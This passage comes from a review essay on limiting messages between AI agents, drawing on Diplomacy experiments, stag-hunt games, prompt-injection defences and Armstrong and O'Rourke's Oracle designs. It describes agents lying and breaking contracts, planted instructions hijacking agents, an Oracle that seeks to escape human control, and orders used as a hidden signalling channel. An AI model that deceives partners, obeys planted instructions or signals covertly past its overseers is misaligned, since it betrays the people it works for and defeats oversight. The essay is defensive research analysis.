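The only finding these studies share about playing strength is that free text had no clear effect on the programs tested. Contracts clearly helped Kramár and colleagues' agents, probably because both parties calculated what a deal was worth and then had to keep it, whereas Cicero's partners ignored most of its suggestions. Messages helped the small models cooperate, but the restaurant game shows that agents can communicate honestly and still not cooperate. Deception rates depended on the game and the partner as well as the model, so a low rate under one rule does not guarantee a low rate elsewhere.

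| Experiment | Same players under more than one rule? | Same game throughout? | Deception compared between rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wongkamjan and colleagues, Cicero only | Yes | Yes | No |
| *Democratizing Diplomacy*, o3 and Kimi-K2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lorè and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| *When Agents Lie* | No | Yes, within each test | No |
| Shi | Yes | No | Yes |

Nobody has tested the same strong Diplomacy agents against the same opponents in silence, with a fixed vocabulary, with contracts and in free text, using one measure of deception throughout. Niculae and colleagues' definition of betrayal would work in all four conditions because it uses only the orders, whereas lies and broken promises can't be counted when players are silent. Recording each agent's private plan before and after the talks, as in the announcement experiment, would help distinguish planned betrayals from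 changes of mind.

Such an experiment would need about 200 games per model under each rule, instead of the 20 run so far, to have a good chance of detecting a change as large as the one in o3's lead. The 20 games with o3 cost about $250, so 200 would have cost around $2,500 at 2025 prices. Games against people would be harder to arrange, but they are the only way to learn whether a restriction that works among programs also protects human players.

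## What a restricted channel confines and what it leaves open

Without an experiment that compares all four communication rules, the case for narrowing an agent's channel depends partly on the argument that an agent with few possible actions has few ways to do harm. This argument holds for the worst the agent could do, but it is much less useful for predicting what the agent will do with the actions it still has.

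Let $M$ be the set of messages an agent may send, and let $H(\pi)$ be the harm that follows if it uses policy $\pi$. Suppose a designer cuts $M$ down to a smaller set, $M'$. Any policy that uses only the messages in $M'$ was already possible under $M$, so

$$\max_{\pi \text{ using } M'} H(\pi) \;\le\; \max_{\pi \text{ using } M} H(\pi).$$

Restricting the channel can't make the agent's worst possible behaviour worse, however capable the agent is, because a more capable agent still chooses from the same list of permitted messages. But it could make the agent's usual behaviour worse. If friendships did restrain o3, for example, silencing it could make it more aggressive. The limit on the worst case also assumes that the other players react to the remaining messages as they did before, which may not be true.

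### Messages, moves and incentives

A designer can limit an agent's messages, limit its moves or change its incentives. These measures are easy to confuse because all three can reduce the number of broken promises. In the Ruhr example, France could promise to support England's attack and then seize Belgium, and each measure affects that plan differently.

| Device | What it changes for France | Can France still promise support and take Belgium? | Example |
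|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on messages | What it can tell England | Yes, if it can still accept a proposal | A DAIDE level |
| Limit on moves | Which orders it can give | No, once it has signed | A binding contract |
| Change of incentives | What it gains or loses by an order | Yes, but it may lose by doing so | Sanctions, fines or payments |

The payment contracts that Christoffersen and colleagues designed let an agent defect whenever it is willing to pay. Tewolde and colleagues likewise chose methods that always left players able to act as they would have in the original game. They also read the models' explanations and found that most decisions rested at least partly on self-interest. Models that had almost always defected without a contract usually cooperated with one, apparently still to earn more points. Incentives can therefore change an agent's behaviour a great deal without changing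 its goals.

A limit's effect also depends on who enforces it. Kramár and colleagues left enforcement to each agent's own code, so the Simple Deviator could ignore its contracts by skipping the step that removes forbidden orders.

In the chip-giving game that Hughes and colleagues used, the game itself blocked forbidden actions, so an agent would have gained nothing by failing to block them in its own programming. Because a limit in the game engine covers every agent that plays there, it avoids the weakness of a limit in the agents' own programming, which fails once a single agent lacks it.

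The DAIDE server checks every bot's messages, whereas Cicero's intents and filters were part of Cicero and did not stop other players from lying.

### Messages that no agent can send

At level 20 of DAIDE, no bot can forward a forged Turkish letter, because forwarding needs level 120. The person running the server can rely on this limit without knowing the bot's goals, how it works or how capable it is. This is the strongest argument for restricting a channel, since few people know these things about a modern neural network.

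Fixed messages are also easy to check and record. *LLM-X* (Lorenzoni, Alencar and Cowan, 2026) describes an exchange where people's personal AI agents could negotiate with one another. An agent can call for proposals, make an offer, accept, reject or acknowledge a message. A gateway checks each message's format before delivering it, and the system keeps a log for later audits. In a two-minute test with twelve agents, the average delay was about 5 to 7 milliseconds. The agents were Python scripts standing in for language models, and the researchers measured speed and message counts, so the test provides no evidence about honesty.

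There is better evidence that a fixed format can block planted instructions. In the Diplomacy experiment with false commands, nearly a third of the attempts worked, and each command reached the recipient as ordinary text. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that keeps text from strangers away from the model that takes actions.

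1. One model reads the untrusted text, such as a product review, an email or a bug report. It has no power to act for the user.
2. It passes on only numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a list that the designer wrote in advance.
3. Another model, which can buy things, send emails or change code, receives these values and decides what to do.

In the shopping task, for example, the first model scores each review from 0 to 10 on how strongly it supports the product and on how relevant it is. The buying model receives the median scores and the number of reviews, but never the reviews. A reviewer who writes that the product is a banned substance and that the agent must leave the page at once can therefore affect only the scores.

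The researchers tested agents with and without this separation. A planted instruction succeeded if it made the shopping agent reject a product it would otherwise have chosen, the calendar agent reveal private appointments, or the bug-fixing agent create an unrelated file.

| Task | Tasks completed, free text | Tasks completed, typed values | Planted instructions that worked, free text | Planted instructions that worked, typed values |
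|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling meetings | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Fixing software bugs | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The zeros follow from the design, since a score of 7 can't contain an instruction. Jacob and colleagues also limit the length of any list the first model passes on, because someone could hide text in a long enough series of numbers.

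The separation does not protect the agent from lies. A seller who posts false reviews may still get a score of 10 for a bad product, and the buying model cannot detect that the score is undeserved. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not prevent misinformation or deception.

### Lies in a one-word vocabulary

Albert's false "yes" was a lie in a fixed vocabulary, and even a single word is enough to mislead a language model. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) tested the effect of one-word messages on groups of four different models playing the stag hunt, a game in which hunting stag brings a large reward only if everybody joins in, while hunting hare always brings a small one. The cooperation rate was zero without messages and 96.7 percent when each model could first broadcast one word. A very narrow channel can therefore carry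 almost all the communication some tasks need.

In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) then programmed one of the four players to lie. Each player earned 10 points if all four hunted stag, 3 points for hunting hare, and nothing for hunting stag when somebody else did not. For five rounds, the liar announced "stag" and hunted hare.

This made a successful stag hunt impossible by design, but the researchers could still observe how the other three players reacted. In the first round, those players chose stag 98 percent of the time and earned nothing from it. By the next round they had noticed the lie and the share had fallen to 43 percent, but it never fell below 27 percent in later rounds. Mixtral and DeepSeek usually gave up on the stag for good and averaged 2.42 points a round, while Qwen and Llama usually did not and averaged 0.45.

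Defenders of restricted channels can reply that lies of this kind are easy to catch. A program can compare the word with the action and then ignore the liar, as a Binary Negotiator would. This would have protected the trusting models after the first round. The experiment also gives no reason to expect such lies from a self-interested agent, because the liar earned 3 points a round and could have earned 10 whenever all four cooperated, although in Diplomacy a liar often does gain by lying.

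El Mir and colleagues also restricted who could see whose messages in an experiment without a liar. In one arrangement, each agent saw messages from only two of the other three. All four agents hunted stag in every round when they weren't told about the restriction, but in only 5 percent of rounds when they were. The researchers suggest that agents who knew about the restriction began to worry about the player they couldn't hear.

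The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the instructions that left out the restriction also left out the number of players. Even when everyone could see every message, the groups succeeded in 70 percent of rounds with the fuller instructions and 100 percent with the shorter ones. Still, the fall from 70 to 5 percent under the fuller instructions is very large. It suggests that restricting a channel can also change how agents treat the remaining messages, contrary to the assumption behind the inequality above.

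The value of a small channel also depends on the incentives. Madmoun and Lahlou tested one-word messages in a game where four players could contribute to a common fund, then spend points to punish one another. The game multiplied the fund before sharing it out.

| Multiplier | Contributions without and with messages | Average payoff without and with messages |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 48% and 71% | 184.4 and 127.5 |
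| 4.0 | 55% and 100% | 457.9 and 480.0 |

With the lower multiplier, messages led the models to contribute more but left them worse off. Madmoun and Lahlou explain that agents who signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment. The same channel helped the group when the multiplier was higher. If the four players share the fund equally, each point a player contributes returns 0.4 points to that player at the lower multiplier and a full point at the higher one. At the higher multiplier, players therefore lose nothing by contributing and no longer have a conflict to resolve.

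### Answers from a short list

Closing a channel doesn't make an agent weak or change its aims. Diplodocus competed well against expert players without exchanging messages, and the Learned Deviator typically kept its contracts for 80 turns or more while it waited for a profitable chance to break them. A limit on messages can confine only the harm that messages cause, but for a system that can only answer questions, that includes any harm it could do.

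Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, examine such systems, which they call Oracles. They assume a worst case in which the Oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, it earns its highest possible reward by escaping human control, and at least one of its possible answers would lead somebody to release it.

A low-bandwidth Oracle can choose answers only from a list that its designers believe contains no dangerous answers. In the most extreme version, it can say only yes or no. For more general questions, the designers could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter messages.

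A short list of allowed answers is not enough if the Oracle also pursues rewards from later questions, because it might give a series of answers that are each harmless but dangerous together. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require that it pursue only the reward for its current answer. Using several Oracles could cause the same problem. Suppose designers consider any message of up to 5 bits safe, which allows 32 different answers, but want to ask a question with 1,024 possible answers. They might ask one Oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5, but nobody has shown that every combined 10-bit message is safe. Designers can address this by checking and rewarding the first half before asking for the second, but only if the first half can be judged right or wrong on its own.

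Diplomacy players can also signal through their orders. A power with three units has about a thousand possible sets of orders on the first turn. Since $\log_2 1000 \approx 10$, those orders could in principle carry about 10 bits to a partner who knew the code. A power with ten units could send about 46 bits. In practice the capacity is much smaller, because an agent that chose all its orders as a code would play terribly, and the other players would see every order. A designer who limits messages to a few bits still has to count the orders as part of the channel.

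Even one safe-looking answer can influence the event it predicts. For example, an Oracle that names the share most likely to rise may cause investors to buy it. Armstrong and O'Rourke advise against asking a low-bandwidth Oracle any question whose answer can make an unlikely outcome likely. Longer answers may add to the risk. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) warns that an Oracle with much freedom over its wording may choose a phrasing that makes its prediction come true.

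Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual Oracle, changes the incentives and leaves the length of the answer unrestricted. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the Oracle's answer from everyone. It waits for the event, then automatically rewards the Oracle for accuracy. At all other times people read the answer, but the Oracle gets no reward. One suitable rule is

$$R = -I_E\,(F - o)^2,$$

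where $F$ is the true value, $o$ is the Oracle's prediction, and $I_E$ is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 if people read it. The best the Oracle can do is to predict what would happen if nobody saw its answer. It gains nothing by manipulating its readers, because it earns no reward when it has any.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people could read a prediction, a company's profit was 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 percent of the predicted figure. If the Oracle predicted 6 for a company that would have made 6 without a prediction, the company made 7.8, so the prediction was wrong. An Oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its public predictions could have predicted 10.5 and been exactly right, since $0.7 \times 6 + 0.6 \times 10.5 = 10.5$, but this would have raised the profit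 by three quarters. The counterfactual Oracle has no reason to steer events, but this makes its public answers less accurate, and its error fell to zero only for hidden answers.

### Typed messages with sentences inside them

Language-model agents increasingly exchange messages with named fields and a fixed format. *MASBench* (Chu, Yu et al., 2026) compared such messages with free dialogue in tasks where each agent saw only part of the information. In one task, two agents each held half the evidence for a question. Separate message types for requests, evidence and answers raised the scores of all five models tested by 1.5 to 28.4 percent and shortened their messages by 45 to 73 percent.

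The gains were larger when five agents with private calendars had to find a meeting time. All the agents in this comparison kept a record of the negotiation.

| Model | Meetings arranged in free dialogue | Meetings arranged with a protocol |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 2% | 42% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 36.5% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38% | 63% |
| Qwen-Plus | 40% | 63.5% |

The protocol also divided the discussion into a search, a round of proposals and a vote, so the improvement can't be attributed to the message format alone. One negotiation shows how the format could help. In free dialogue, four agents voted yes to a time that suited everyone, but the fifth only repeated the time. The leader kept waiting for a vote, and the group never arranged the meeting. Under the protocol, each agent voted with a 0 or a 1, and the group agreed on that same time. The agents all shared a goal,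 so these results don't show whether typed messages reduce lying.

A type also doesn't necessarily limit what a message can contain. In the task with divided evidence, tags marked each question and reply, but the agents could write any sentence between them. A planted instruction would fit between the tags, but not into a vote of 0 or 1. An agent that has to send free text has the same weakness. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) gives the example of an agent that reads a calendar and emails John. Even if the agent fixes its steps before reading the calendar, an instruction planted there can alter the content of the email.

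Many systems used by real agents share this limitation. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 protocols for communication between agents and found that most deliver messages and check their form well but do little to clarify or verify their meaning. For example, an order to "book a flight to Springfield" can pass every format check without specifying which Springfield the sender means. DAIDE's peace agreements had a similar problem, since two bots could accept the same agreement but define peace differently.

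A tidy format may even encourage misplaced trust. In another of Chu and colleagues' tasks, an agent carrying four units of sand reached a warehouse and could see that the warehouse had no room for sand. A teammate's earlier message had listed room for four units, and the agent tried to unload anyway, "trusting the team's verified report" over what it could see. Nobody had lied, but a deliberately false report in the same field might have misled the agent just as easily. This is a single case, and the agent might also have trusted the report if it had been written as an ordinary sentence.

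Restricting a channel can make an agent less effective. The clearest evidence is the bug-fixing experiment, in which the agent's success rate fell by 23 percentage points when it lost access to the original report. Jacob and colleagues attribute the drop to the importance of ordinary-language context in bug reports. The shopping and calendar agents did no worse under restriction, probably because the designers could list in advance what those agents needed to know. People may need free text even where agents can do without it. Human Diplomacy players apologise, reassure and explain, and they expect more than a list of orders, so Cicero could hardly have joined their league using only three-letter codes.

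A designer can sometimes keep free text by controlling what information goes into it. In the bug-fixing system, one model writes several repair plans in ordinary language after seeing only the typed summary and a clean copy of the code. Another model, which has read the untrusted report, compares the plans but can return only the number of the best one. The acting model then receives a full written plan that no planted instruction could have shaped. A Diplomacy agent could likewise explain its plans to its owner in ordinary language and send its rivals only fixed messages. It would then be less able to persuade its rivals, but it could still mislead its owner.

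### Where the comparison with Diplomacy weakens

Diplomacy has complete and fixed rules, so a designer can list every legal order and write a message for each. Kramár and colleagues note that their agents also depend on a known model of the game with no element of chance. Nobody can list every possible step in repairing software or arranging a business deal, so a designer of a channel for such tasks must either leave out something the agent may need to say or add a free-text field, which gives up much of the protection.

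Every player can also see the whole board and, after each turn, every order. A log of messages is useful because other players can compare it with what happened. In Chu and colleagues' calendar task, agents see only their own appointments. If one falsely said it was busy on Tuesday, the log would record the statement but the others couldn't check it. Restricted messages are therefore likely to do less to expose lies where agents have private information, though they would block planted instructions just as well.

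The seven players stay the same throughout a game, which matters most for incentives because a deviator can't escape a sanctioning agent by leaving and returning under another name. On an open network, a deviator might do this unless somebody checks identities. A gateway that limits messages doesn't have this problem, because it applies the same rules to newcomers.

Only one Diplomacy player can win outright, so allies eventually have a reason to betray each other. Agents that arrange a meeting or fix a program together can all succeed and may have little to gain by lying, so Diplomacy probably exaggerates the danger of betrayal in such work. It may also understate the harm that honest cooperation can do to outsiders. When England and France make a deal, Germany is also a player and can respond with its own armies and alliances. But if two companies' sales agents used a short list of truthful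 messages to agree on higher prices, their customers might never learn that the agents had talked.
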